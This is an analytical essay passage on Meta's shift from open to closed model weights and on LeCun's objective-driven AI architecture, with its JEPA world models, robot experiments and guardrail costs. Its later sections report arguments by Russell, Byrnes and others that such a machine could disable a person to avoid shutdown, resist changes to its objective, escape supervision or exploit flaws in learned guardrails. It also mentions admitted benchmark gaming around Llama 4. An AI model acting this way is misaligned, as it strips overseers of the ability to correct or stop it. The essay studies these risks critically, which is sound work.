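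Both arguments would still apply to a dangerous model, because they are about who controls AI and whom it serves. The benefits of releasing the model would then have to outweigh the harm it could do. But neither argument requires a company to publish its most capable model. An assistant that speaks Wolof well doesn't have to be able to break into a web browser, so a company could publish a good model and keep its best one private. This compromise works only while the open model is good enough that people choose it. If the closed assistants are much better, a few companies will still control what most people read.

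LeCun's argument about outside scrutiny is partly right. He told the committee that Meta's testers had spent thousands of hours trying to make Llama 2 produce dangerous content, that invited hackers had tested it too, and that people who used the published model kept reporting problems. Openness improves ordinary software because a flaw usually harms the person running the program, who therefore wants the fix. But when a model helps with an attack, it harms somebody else, and the attacker has good reason to keep the old version. Outside researchers can also examine a model without its developer publishing the weights. Ding cited a proposal by his former colleague Toby Shevlane that companies give researchers access to versions saved at different stages of training.

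The argument that good AI will defeat bad AI is the hardest to judge. At the hearing, LeCun said there are far more good people than bad ones, and that the good people are better educated and have more resources. His evidence was that AI had greatly improved the removal of terrorist propaganda from social networks. He told TIME that smarter, good AIs would take down badly behaved ones, much as police and armies do. The interviewer objected that the police have a monopoly on the use of force, and that no such monopoly would exist in a world of open AI. LeCun answered that anyone in the United States can buy a gun. Asked whether that was going well, he said guns were a much bigger danger to Americans than AI. The comparison with guns hardly helps his case, because people still get shot even though American police have better weapons and far more resources than most criminals.

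Defenders can have more resources than attackers and still lose. If 1,000 hospitals use the same faulty program and 990 install the patch in time, an attacker can still break into the other ten. Defenders against a new disease also need vaccines, which take time to make however good their AI is. Where better AI helps defenders, it helps most if they get it before attackers do. Anthropic's Project Glasswing tried to give them that lead by sharing Claude Mythos Preview with selected organisations, whereas publishing a model's weights gives it to both sides on the same day.

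Open models are still useful to defenders who don't get early access. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg writes that Hugging Face relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities when responding to its security incident. He also says defenders will have more computing power than attackers, and so will get more out of the same models. That is plausible for a large company or a government, but much less so for a small hospital.

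### From Llama to Muse

Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023 and continued to publish new versions until 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that in 2024 Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", but said on a podcast that it might not be safe if AI's capabilities changed significantly. VentureBeat reports that Llama 4 received mixed reviews in 2025, and that there were eventually admissions of gaming benchmarks. Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work and put Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, in charge. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source".

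| Date | Model | What Meta did with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Gave them to approved researchers; they then leaked |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Published them |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Published them |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Kept them private |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, a small model | Published them |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder, Meta's most advanced model | Kept them private |
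| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Published them after extra safety training |

At first, Muse Spark was even less accessible than the closed models of Meta's rivals. Fortune (2026) reported that people could use it in Meta's own assistant, but only selected partners could connect their programs to it, although Meta said it hoped to open later versions. Wang later gave Bloomberg a safety reason for keeping the weights private. He said that early in its training, the model had "triggered some high risk areas", especially biological risk, as quoted in telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*.

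If Wang's account is right, Meta's tests contradicted LeCun's claim that language models add nothing to a search engine. A model that only repeated what Google finds should not have set off a warning about biological risk. But a model that reaches a warning level is still far from being able to help somebody make a weapon, and Wang was describing the model early in its training. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the remaining risk acceptable for use in Meta AI, where the company could still monitor requests and withdraw the model.

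Meta released Muse Spark Open six months after the original Muse Spark. It says that it gave the model extra safety training because open weights need special consideration, and that the model met its thresholds for release. Lambert thinks the model is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with this training added, which lowered its score on a general index of ability by only about one point. The extra training makes casual misuse harder, but someone determined to misuse the model can try to remove that training's effects with further training. The documentation also recommends adding more guardrails, which an attacker would leave out. The most informative test for a decision about open weights is therefore one that measures what the model can do once somebody has removed its refusals.

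### Safety or commerce?

According to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Wang cited security and performance as reasons for keeping Meta's most advanced technology closed. Money is an obvious third reason. In 2024, Zuckerberg explained that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue", because Meta, unlike its closed competitors, didn't depend on selling access to models. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* quotes him and adds that closed models give companies more control over how they make money. The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026) says that the new laboratory gave priority to models that Meta could keep proprietary and charge for.

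Meta's decisions since then fit both explanations. It publishes models weaker than its best one, as a company would do either to prevent misuse or to protect a product. The extra safety training supports the safety explanation, since it delayed the release and slightly weakened the model. The licence supports the commercial explanation. According to Lambert, companies that earn more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta to offer products built on Muse Spark Open.

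The timing suggests that commercial motives came before safety concerns. Zuckerberg was already preparing people for closed models in July 2025, nine months before the release of Muse Spark. Meta had by then fallen behind its rivals and was spending billions of dollars to catch up. The test results that Wang described could have delayed the open version of Muse Spark, but they probably don't explain the whole change of policy. The safety explanation would be more convincing if Meta withheld an outdated model with little commercial value, or published its best model after it had passed the tests.

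Meta still publicly defends open models, but no longer by arguing that they are weak. In his August essay, Zuckerberg predicts superintelligence within a few years and argues for giving it to everyone, so that people and institutions can keep one another in check. This is close to LeCun's argument about concentration of power, but without his reassurance that language models can't become dangerously intelligent. Zuckerberg says Meta should keep reducing the biological and chemical weapons risks in its models, and that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "then we should adjust our strategy". That could work for a model kept on Meta's own computers. If the harm came from a model whose weights Meta had published, the company could keep the next one private, but people would still have their copies of the first.

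## How objective-driven AI is meant to work

LeCun hopes to achieve safe, human-level AI through objective-driven AI, a different kind of system from a language model. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) divides this system into six modules. LeCun acknowledged that other researchers had already proposed almost all of the parts, and he offered the paper as a plan for fitting them together.

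### The six modules

| Module | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Signals from cameras and other sensors | An estimate of the present state of the world |
| World model | A state and a proposed sequence of actions | The states that would probably follow |
| Cost | A present or predicted state | One number, the "energy", which is higher for worse states |
| Actor | The present state, and the predicted costs of the plans it proposes | An improved plan, and finally an action |
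| Short-term memory | States and their costs | The stored states and costs that other modules look up |
| Configurator | Information from all the other modules | Settings that prepare each module for the task |

The cost module decides what kind of behaviour the machine will show. It adds up two groups of terms:

C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ · ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ · TCⱼ(s)

The terms ICᵢ make up the intrinsic cost, which engineers build into the machine. For a robot, they might penalise a low battery, extreme heat or too much force on a joint. LeCun also suggests terms that reward curiosity and make human pain unpleasant to the machine. He says these terms must not change through learning or outside interference, because the machine's behaviour could then drift. The configurator can still adjust the weights uᵢ and vⱼ, so that the machine can concentrate on one goal at a time.

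The terms TCⱼ form the critic, a trained network that estimates how high the intrinsic cost will be later. To train it, the system takes a past state from memory, along with the intrinsic cost recorded some time δ afterwards, and adjusts the critic to reduce

(IC(s at time τ + δ) − TC(s at time τ))²

Suppose a robot leaves its charger with the battery at 10% and runs out of power an hour later. Nothing was wrong when it left, but the critic learns to give that state a high cost. The robot can then avoid the mistake without simulating the whole hour.

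LeCun gives the machine a single world model, which the configurator adapts to each task, so the machine can concentrate on only one complex task at a time. He left open how the configurator would learn to break a task into steps.

### Choosing a plan

In his 2024 Harvard slides, LeCun separated the cost into a task objective, which measures how far the final state is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which apply to every state along the way. The machine starts from its estimate of the present state, s₀, and predicts each later state from the one before:

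sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

It then looks for the actions a₀ to a_{T−1} that minimise

C_task(s_T) + Σₜ Σₖ Gₖ(sₜ)

Here the first sum runs over the predicted states s₁ to s_T, and each Gₖ is one guardrail cost. Suppose a warehouse robot has to reach a shelf but a worker is in the way. Driving straight to the shelf has a task cost of 0 but adds a guardrail cost of 50 for passing too close to the worker. Driving round the worker also reaches the shelf and adds no guardrail cost, so the robot takes that route. If boxes block the detour, the robot can stop six metres short at a cost of 6, which is still lower than 50. This example doesn't establish whether such terms would keep people safe in practice, and the robot can only avoid a collision that its world model predicts.

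The search can use any of several methods. If every module is differentiable, the machine can calculate how a small change in each action would change the total cost, and improve the whole plan a little at a time. For choices such as turning left or right, it can search a tree of possibilities instead.

LeCun calls this procedure "identical to Model Predictive Control", a standard engineering technique. The controller of a chemical reactor, for example, might plan the next hour of heating, carry out only the first minute, measure the temperature and plan again. Repeated measurement keeps small prediction errors from adding up. One difference from the classical technique, according to the position paper, is that the machine learns its world model and part of its cost from data. An engineer can usually write down equations for how a reactor behaves, but nobody can do that for a kitchen or a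 street. LeCun recommends this kind of control over reinforcement learning, which he would use only to correct the world model or the critic after a plan turns out differently than predicted.

Planning every movement in this way would be slow, so the 2022 design also has a faster mode. The actor trains a second network to imitate the plans that the slow search produced. In the fast mode, which would handle some of the machine's work, this network goes directly from the present state to an action without using the world model or the cost.

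### From New York University to Paris

LeCun proposes planning at several levels of detail. His example in the slides is his own trip from his office at New York University to Paris. Nobody could plan a long journey as a series of muscle movements, because a 12-hour trip lasts more than 43 million milliseconds and the right movement for each one can't be predicted before leaving.

| Level | Starting point | What the plan has to reduce | Actions | Details to settle |
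|---|---|---|---|---|
| The journey | At NYU | Distance to Paris | Go to the airport, catch a plane | Taxi or train, which airport, which airline |
| Getting to the airport | Sitting in the office | Distance to the airport | Go down to the street, take a taxi | Traffic, obstacles, whether to hail a taxi or call one |
| Leaving the building | In the chair | Distance to the street | Stand up, walk to the door, open it | Where the furniture and other people are |

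(The last row follows a similar example in the position paper, about commuting to work.)

An action at the top level sets an objective for the level below. "Go to the airport" gives the second level the objective of reducing the distance to the airport, and the second level looks for actions that do so. The process continues down to muscle commands, which the machine can choose only when it sees what is in front of it, such as a door. Each level has its own world model. The upper ones predict further ahead but in less detail, so the top level can predict that a taxi will reach the airport in about an hour without predicting its lane changes. In the slides, guardrails apply at every level.

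Uncertainty makes the search harder. If each step has two possible outcomes, 20 steps have more than a million, so the machine has to ignore most of them. LeCun suggests planning for either the average case or the worst case.

LeCun's approach requires the machine to learn the intermediate actions itself. A person knows that "getting to the airport" is a useful step, but most existing methods of hierarchical planning need a programmer to supply such steps. In 2022, LeCun could offer only a sketch of how a machine might learn them.

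### How a JEPA learns to predict

LeCun wrote in 2022 that designing and training the world model was arguably the main obstacle to real progress in AI "over the next decades". He proposed JEPA, an architecture whose abstract representations leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

During training, one encoder turns the present observation x into a list of numbers, s_x. Another encoder, which may be a copy of the first, turns the later observation y into s_y. A predictor then tries to compute s_y from s_x, the action a and an extra variable z, and training reduces the prediction error:

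E = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, a, z))

D measures the distance between the two lists. The variable z carries information about the future that the present doesn't contain. In LeCun's example, x is a video of a car approaching a fork in the road. The encoders can leave out the trees and the texture of the pavement, but the car's direction is too important to omit. With z = 0 the predictor puts the car on the left branch, and with z = 1 on the right.

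The training rule allows a useless solution. If both encoders output the same numbers for every image, the predictor is always right and the error is zero, but the representation contains no information. Researchers call this collapse. A model that predicts pixels can't reach zero error this way because the pixels are given, whereas a JEPA produces its own targets.

One remedy is VICReg, short for variance-invariance-covariance regularisation, which LeCun helped to develop. It computes the representations v of a whole batch of examples and adds two penalties to the prediction error:

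L = prediction error + α · Σⱼ max(0, γ − std(vⱼ)) + β · Σ_{i≠j} cov(vᵢ, vⱼ)²

The first penalty applies when one of the numbers, vⱼ, varies too little from one example to the next, so the encoder can't give every image the same output. The second applies when two of the numbers rise and fall together. Without it, the encoder could satisfy the first penalty by repeating a single piece of information across many of the numbers.

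VICReg leaves developers with several settings to balance. PLDM, a world model based on it, has seven terms in its training objective. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, replaced them with two:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

Here zₜ₊₁ is the representation of the next frame and ẑₜ₊₁ is the prediction. SIGReg pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution, a round cloud of points that spreads equally in every direction, which a collapsed encoder can't produce. Testing the shape of a cloud in 192 dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg projects the points onto 1,024 random lines, measures how far their distribution on each line is from a bell curve, and averages the results. This shortcut is based on Cramér and Wold's theorem that if the points have the right distribution on every possible line, the whole cloud has the right distribution.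 Developers have only λ to adjust.

### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arms

Meta ran the largest test of these ideas on real robots while LeCun still worked there. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video and had the network predict the representations of the missing parts. To prevent collapse, they took the targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder and trained only the side that made the predictions, instead of using VICReg or SIGReg. This works well, but LeCun concedes in his slides that "we don't completely understand why".

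The video encoder had not been trained on actions, so Assran and colleagues froze it and trained a second network, with 300 million parameters, on under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. This network predicts the representation of the next frame from the current frame and a movement of the arm.

The robot receives its goal as a photograph. The planner samples 800 possible movements, predicts the result of each, and keeps the ones whose results look most like the goal. It then samples new movements close to those and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out the best movement and looks again. The team tried it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to copy human demonstrations.

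| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the empty hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for a system that had not been trained on data from either laboratory or on these particular tasks, but they are rough because each task had only 20 trials. V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one, which makes little sense unless chance or the extra help described below made the difference.

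The team also tested LeCun's claim that predicting abstract representations works better than generating video. They adapted Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, to the same robot data and planned with it in one of the laboratories. Planning each movement took four minutes with Cosmos, compared with 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, and the robot never managed to pick up an object and place it using Cosmos. This supports LeCun's claim, although Cosmos was so slow that only a tenth as many possible movements were tested with it.

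V-JEPA 2 needed a good deal of human help. In the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the hand gripping the object and another of the object near its destination, and the program switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. People therefore did the upper level of the planning. In the timed comparison, the program planned only one movement ahead, and no movement could exceed about 13 centimetres. Computing the 18 movements of a full attempt took nearly five minutes. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

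They would like to let users state goals in words instead of pictures, and suggest connecting the world model to a language model. In a separate experiment, they had already connected the video encoder to a language model, and the combined system answered questions about videos as well as the best models of its size at the time.

### LeWorldModel

*LeWorldModel* describes a much smaller system than V-JEPA 2. It has 15 million parameters, and a single graphics processor can train it in a few hours. It learns the encoder and the predictor together, directly from images and recorded actions, without a pretrained encoder or any reward. The four tests all take place in simulation:

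- In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position.
- In OGBench-Cube, a robot arm moves a cube.
- In Two-Room, a dot travels between two rooms.
- In Reacher, an arm with two joints moves into a target pose.

LeWorldModel finished planning in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a world model that uses a large pretrained image encoder. It did better than DINO-WM on Push-T and Reacher but worse on the other two tasks, including Two-Room, the simplest of the four. Maes and colleagues suspect that SIGReg caused the weaker result on Two-Room, because it forces the model to spread its representations of a very simple world across 192 dimensions.

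They also borrowed a test from research on babies, who look longer at events that seem impossible. When an object suddenly jumped to another place, the model's prediction error rose sharply. When an object changed colour, which is surprising but breaks no law of motion, the error rose less and was not statistically different from the error on an ordinary video. The model had evidently learned something about how objects move, at least in these small worlds.

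### Predictions that feed on predictions

LeWorldModel looks several steps ahead by predicting the next state, treating that prediction as an observation, and predicting again. A language model generates tokens the same way, so LeCun's objection that its errors compound also applies to his own design.

How quickly the errors compound depends on the world as well as the model. An error that grows by 20% at each step is about 15 times as large after 15 steps, while one that shrinks by 20% at each step falls to less than 4% of its original size. Pushing a block is closer to the first case, because a slight error about where the hand touches the block changes where the block goes.

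In *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how LeWorldModel's prediction error grows as it predicts more steps. On Push-T, its mean squared error was 0.031 over the first five steps and 0.185 over the first 15, about six times as large. On Reacher, the error only doubled. They then had LeWorldModel plan 50 actions at once and carry them all out without new observations.

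Gao and Xu (2026), in *Fast LeWorldModel*, tested the same model with the usual method, in which it plans 25 actions at a time.

| Task | LeWorldModel, usual method (Gao and Xu) | LeWorldModel, 50 actions without looking (Feng and colleagues) | Parallel model, 50 actions without looking (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 96% | 28% | 29% |
| OGBench-Cube | 74% | 29% | 39% |
| Two-Room | 87% | 50% | 55% |
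| Reacher | 86% | 64% | 97% |

The results in the first column come from a different and probably easier test, so the lack of feedback explains only part of the drop. When Feng and colleagues gave their own model a new observation and had it replan every five actions, its success rate on Push-T rose from 29% to 49%, still far below 96%.

Both teams tried to fix the problem by predicting all future states at once from the present state and the planned actions, so that no prediction becomes the input to the next. Gao and Xu raised average success on the usual test from 85.8% to 90.5% and halved the planning time. Feng and colleagues' parallel model nearly eliminated the error on Reacher. On Push-T, its error was about half of LeWorldModel's but still grew fivefold between the first five steps and the first 15. Most of that growth must have another cause, most likely that the distant future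 is harder to predict.

Model predictive control limits the buildup of prediction errors because each new observation replaces a predicted state with the observed one. This is LeCun's best answer to the charge of inconsistency, and a good one. But language models that work as agents can correct their errors in the same way when they run a program and read the error message.

### What the prototypes leave out

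V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel contain working versions of three of the six modules: perception, a short-range world model, and an actor that searches for good actions. They include only the simplest form of the cost module, which measures the distance between the predicted state and a picture of the goal. Neither planner has a guardrail term or a critic. V-JEPA 2 does limit how far the robot arm can move at once, but the researchers set that limit because longer movements were unlike the training data. These experiments therefore did not test the parts that LeCun relies on to make the design safe.

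Neither system has a configurator, and their memory goes back only a few frames. Both predictors also lack the variable z, so in LeCun's example of a fork in the road they could average the possible outcomes, as he criticises pixel-predicting models for doing. A JEPA can at least drop the details that don't matter, though.

Planning over several levels is the largest gap. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that their planner works only over short horizons, and Gao and Xu point out that longer plans also require searching through far more combinations of actions. They suggest combining their model with a hierarchical planner that LeCun and others proposed in April 2026. For now, these systems can push a block or lift a cup towards a goal that a person has photographed, which is comparable to part of opening the office door in the Paris trip example.

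### AMI Labs

LeCun launched AMI Labs in December 2025 to build the general system, and the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) described it as one of the best-funded attempts to go against the prevailing view in AI. The article also reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May had strengthened the theoretical case for JEPA but shown that current models remain brittle.

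The company has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. These fields have plenty of measurements that nobody has put into words, which fits LeCun's argument that text isn't enough. But in September 2026, Michael Rabbat, the company's vice-president for world models and a leader of the V-JEPA 2 project, said it was still in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products.

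Outsiders therefore have to judge the approach mainly by published research. Meta released the code for V-JEPA 2, and the code for LeWorldModel is also public, but *LeWorldModel* lists universities and a Samsung laboratory as affiliations, not AMI Labs.

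## Whether hardwired guardrails would make such systems safe

Since the prototypes have no guardrails to test, the case that LeCun's design is safe is still theoretical. It starts from the fact that developers can't write a fine-tuning example for every request. In his published conversation with Manyika, LeCun said there is always "a long tail of other questions and prompts" outside the training set. He was talking about foolish answers more than harmful ones, but the examples used to teach refusals are incomplete in the same way. A model that has learned to refuse a plain request may comply when somebody disguises it as a scene in a play.

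LeCun told the journalist Nicholas Thompson in July 2025 that the user's request to an objective-driven system would set only the task objective, and that the same guardrails would apply however strange the request was (transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, 2025). He said the system "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails", which would make it "safe by construction". He also said that designing the guardrails was "not a solved problem".

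Designers can guarantee that the system looks for the plan it predicts will best meet its objectives. But whether that plan is safe depends on whether the objectives measure the right things and the predictions are correct.

Even the narrower guarantee has gaps in the 2022 design. The fast mode acts without computing the costs, so its network has learned the guardrails only from examples, like a fine-tuned language model. The configurator, which is also trained, can lower a guardrail's weight. LeCun could close these gaps by checking every action against the guardrails and keeping their weights constant, but the checks would slow the fast mode.

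### A penalty and a hard limit

LeCun describes guardrails in two mathematically different ways. In his Harvard slides, he treats them as costs that the planner adds to the cost of the task, so the system will choose a harmful plan if its benefit to the task outweighs the added cost. In a post of February 2026, he called them constraints that the system "must" obey, which rule out a harmful plan whatever its benefit.

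Suppose a delivery robot can wait for a crowd to clear (plan A) or push through it (plan B). Waiting has a task cost of 10 and does no harm. Pushing through has a task cost of 2 and does harm of 5. With a penalty, the robot minimises

total cost = task cost + w · predicted harm

where w is the weight on harm.

| Rule | World model predicts B's harm correctly, as 5 | World model predicts B's harm as 1 |
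|---|---|---|
| Penalty, w = 1 | A costs 10, B costs 7: robot chooses B | A costs 10, B costs 3: robot chooses B |
| Penalty, w = 2 | A costs 10, B costs 12: robot chooses A | A costs 10, B costs 4: robot chooses B |
| Hard limit, harm at most 2 | B is forbidden: robot chooses A | B is allowed and cheaper: robot chooses B |

The hard limit prevents the system from accepting predicted harm above the limit, however valuable the task. But like the penalty, it fails when the prediction is wrong. A penalty weight of 9 or a limit of zero would keep the robot on plan A despite the bad prediction, but this much caution also rules out useful actions. Every car journey carries some risk, so a car with a limit of zero would never drive. Neither rule helps if the world model predicts no harm at all.

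When predictions are uncertain, the designer must also choose whether the system plans for the average case or the worst case. If a plan has a 1% chance of causing harm of 100, planning for the average case counts the harm as 1, which is within the limit of 2, while planning for the worst case counts it as 100. LeCun's slides allow either method. Worst-case planning is safer, but almost any action could lead to some terrible outcome, so the car may again stay in the garage. A hard limit also needs a fallback for situations in which every plan breaks it, and stopping, which works for a warehouse robot, isn't possible for an aircraft in flight.

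### Submission, empathy and kitchen knives

Someone also has to define what counts as harm under these rules. In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving AI a "maternal instinct" so that it would not threaten humanity (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). LeCun answered on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of objective-driven AI. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* reports that he considered two guardrails essential, submission to humans and empathy. He would add many simple ones. Two of his examples, given in The Decoder, are that a robot should not run people over and that it should not swing its arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

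An engineer could write the knife rule as a formula, such as

G = c · v / d

where v is the speed of the arm, d is the distance to the nearest person, and c is larger when the hand holds a knife. Even this simple rule relies on learned parts. None of the numbers in a JEPA's representation is labelled "person", so developers would have to train a detector to find people in them. If the world model goes on learning, the numbers may change their meaning while the guardrail stays the same. A commenter on the forum post *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* raised this problem, asking how anyone could reliably point to something inside such a changing model.

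Submission to humans is much harder to define. The definition would have to specify which humans a household robot should obey, since its owner, the owner's child and a burglar are all human. Empathy can also conflict with submission, for example when a patient tells a nursing robot to stop a painful treatment that the doctor has ordered. LeCun has not published a rule for such cases. According to The Decoder, he accepted in his debate with Adam Brown that the morality of machines will depend on how people define the goals and guardrails.

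### Plans that exploit a learned guardrail

Nobody can write a formula for human suffering, so developers would probably train a network to recognise it. Steven Byrnes, who works full time on how to give AI safe motivations, tried to work out how in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). In his proposal, people watch video recorded by a robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are joyful, in pain or praising the robot. Developers train a network to predict the ratings, then freeze the network and put it in the cost module.

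Byrnes then asks which situations would get the best score. One candidate is a room full of people strapped to beds on endless drips of morphine and heroin, who seem joyful, feel no pain and keep praising the machine for the drugs. Another is a film of happy people with textures edited so that the network gives it an absurdly high rating. Byrnes argues that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to expect that a machine wouldn't pursue either, though he doesn't claim that it necessarily would.

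The planner makes the network's errors more dangerous because it searches for plans with low costs, and a harmful plan that the network mistakes for a kind one has a low cost. Suppose the network misjudges a share q of dangerous plans. If the errors are independent, the chance that it catches all of n dangerous plans is

P(all caught) = (1 − q)ⁿ

This is the formula that LeCun used against language models. V-JEPA 2's planner samples 800 possible movements in each round. If each dangerous plan has a 0.1% chance of looking harmless, a planner that considers 800 of them has a 55% chance of finding at least one that does. After ten such rounds, the chance is above 99.9%. This assumes that the errors are independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for tokens, since similar plans will get similar scores. The planner will also choose a misjudged plan only if it does well on the task. But a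 stronger planner considers more plans, so a guardrail that is good enough for a weak planner may not be good enough for a strong one. Freezing the network stops it from drifting but leaves its existing mistakes in place.

Byrnes also objects to some of the drives LeCun wants to build in. A machine that avoids running out of power has a reason to make sure people can't stop it from charging, and one that avoids damage has a reason to keep away from people who might damage it. A curious machine has a reason to escape supervision if its supervisors forbid the most interesting experiments. LeCun described curiosity to Manyika as taking actions whose results are uncertain and then correcting the world model. This is useful in a laboratory, but it could be dangerous in a power station. Developers could limit curiosity to training in simulation, but a machine meant to keep learning in the world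 would need some of it later.

Byrnes acknowledges that he was guessing how LeCun would build the empathy term. He thinks the problem is unsolved but not impossible, because human brains evidently contain something that makes most people care about others. He also thinks nobody should build such machines before solving it.

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* is more favourable to the design. An objective-driven system makes an explicit plan before acting, so people could examine the predicted states and block a plan that leads to disaster. That would be an advantage over a network that produces an action directly. But people would have to understand the predicted states, and a JEPA does not express them as pictures or sentences.

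### When better predictions give worse plans

Min, Li and colleagues measured the prediction errors of LeWorldModel and four other world models in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (October 2026). They reset a simulated robot or object to the same starting state hundreds of times, carried out a different sequence of actions each time, and compared the actual results with the predicted ones.

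They divided the prediction error into two parts. If zⱼ is the real result of plan j, pⱼ is the prediction, and a bar marks the average over all the plans, then

mean ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + mean ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

The first term on the right is an error that all the plans share. The second is the error in how the plans differ from one another. Suppose two plans would really cause harm of 0 and 5. A model that predicts 10 and 15 has a large error, but it still ranks the plans correctly. A model that predicts 3 and 2 has a much smaller error and recommends the harmful plan. (A penalty works with the first model, because adding 10 to both plans changes nothing. A hard limit of 2 would forbid both.)

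The error shared across plans was larger than the error that differed between them in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Min and colleagues then used the real results to correct one kind of error at a time. In six of the 14, correcting the differences between plans led to better choices than correcting the shared error, even though it left more total error. A separate experiment with LeWorldModel had the opposite result on two tasks. Developers therefore can't tell from the size of an error how much it will affect a machine's decisions.

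The study also measured how well LeWorldModel ranked 300 possible plans, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. On Push-T, a block-pushing task, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.63 when the researchers replaced the predicted results with the real ones. On Reacher, it rose from 0.46 to 0.98. On the cube-moving task, it stayed near zero even with the real results, because the cost didn't reflect where the cube was.

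When Min and colleagues removed the term that prevents LeWorldModel's representations from collapsing, its prediction error fell about ten-thousandfold, but the model did worse on every task.

These experiments included no guardrails or people to protect. Each model only had to reach a goal in a small simulated world. All 300 plans came from the last round of LeWorldModel's search, so they were probably very similar, and ranking them is harder than telling a collision from a near miss. LeWorldModel usually succeeds at these tasks despite ranking plans poorly. But a guardrail would use the same kind of prediction, and the study shows that a low average error is not enough evidence that a planner will avoid the worst option. Retraining the model to better predict the differences between plans produced no confirmed improvement in planning.

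### The coffee robot

LeCun had answered many of these worries before he published his design. In September 2019, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI would have no survival instinct because it had never needed to evolve. Their article, *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), started a long argument on Facebook with Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and others. The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

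Russell replied that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off. His example was a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Somebody may switch the robot off, with probability p, and the robot can press a button that disables that person. If delivering the coffee is worth V, its expected reward is

(1 − p) · V without pressing the button, and V after pressing it

So pressing the button is the best plan whenever p is above zero. The instrumental convergence thesis is the more general claim that very different goals give a machine the same reasons to stay running, gather resources and stop people from changing its goals.

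LeCun's main reply was that nobody would be stupid enough to leave out a safeguard. LeCun is right about Russell's example. If V is 100 and p is 1%, disabling the person gains only 1, so a penalty of 2 for pressing the button is enough to prevent it. In other situations, the penalty would also have to cover locking the door, hiding, making copies of itself, and talking the person out of switching it off. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone, but Russell answered that he wanted to prevent that too. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said there were too many exceptions to write each one into an objective.

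LeCun also said that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of jobs with a clear end, and is a good argument for giving machines such jobs. But running a factory or keeping a network secure is never finished, so the reason to protect itself would remain.

He added that engineers must be able to change the objective when something goes wrong. His 2022 design seems to rule this out, since nothing outside the machine may change its intrinsic cost. He could mean that the machine must not change its own costs but its engineers may. Instrumental convergence then gives the machine a reason to resist the change, because a machine that plans under its current objective will predict that it would achieve that objective less well if it were given a new one. It would need a further guardrail against resisting changes, and engineers would have to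 get that guardrail right before they needed to change the objective.

LeCun said that if everything else fails, people can attack the machine physically, since even a virus can kill something far more intelligent than itself. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that the more intelligent side always wins, but also a good reason to doubt his premise that only very intelligent systems are dangerous.

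The last safeguard LeCun proposed was a second machine built to stop the first. Bengio understood Russell's worry to be that such a machine would have weapons and might also be badly designed. LeCun answered that it would be like the police, with authority only over AI. He also suggested that equally powerful AI could set the objectives, as in a generative adversarial network, where one network learns to make pictures and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased, and that training the picture-maker against a discriminator that no longer learns doesn't work. The same problem applies to a guardrail network that nobody may retrain.

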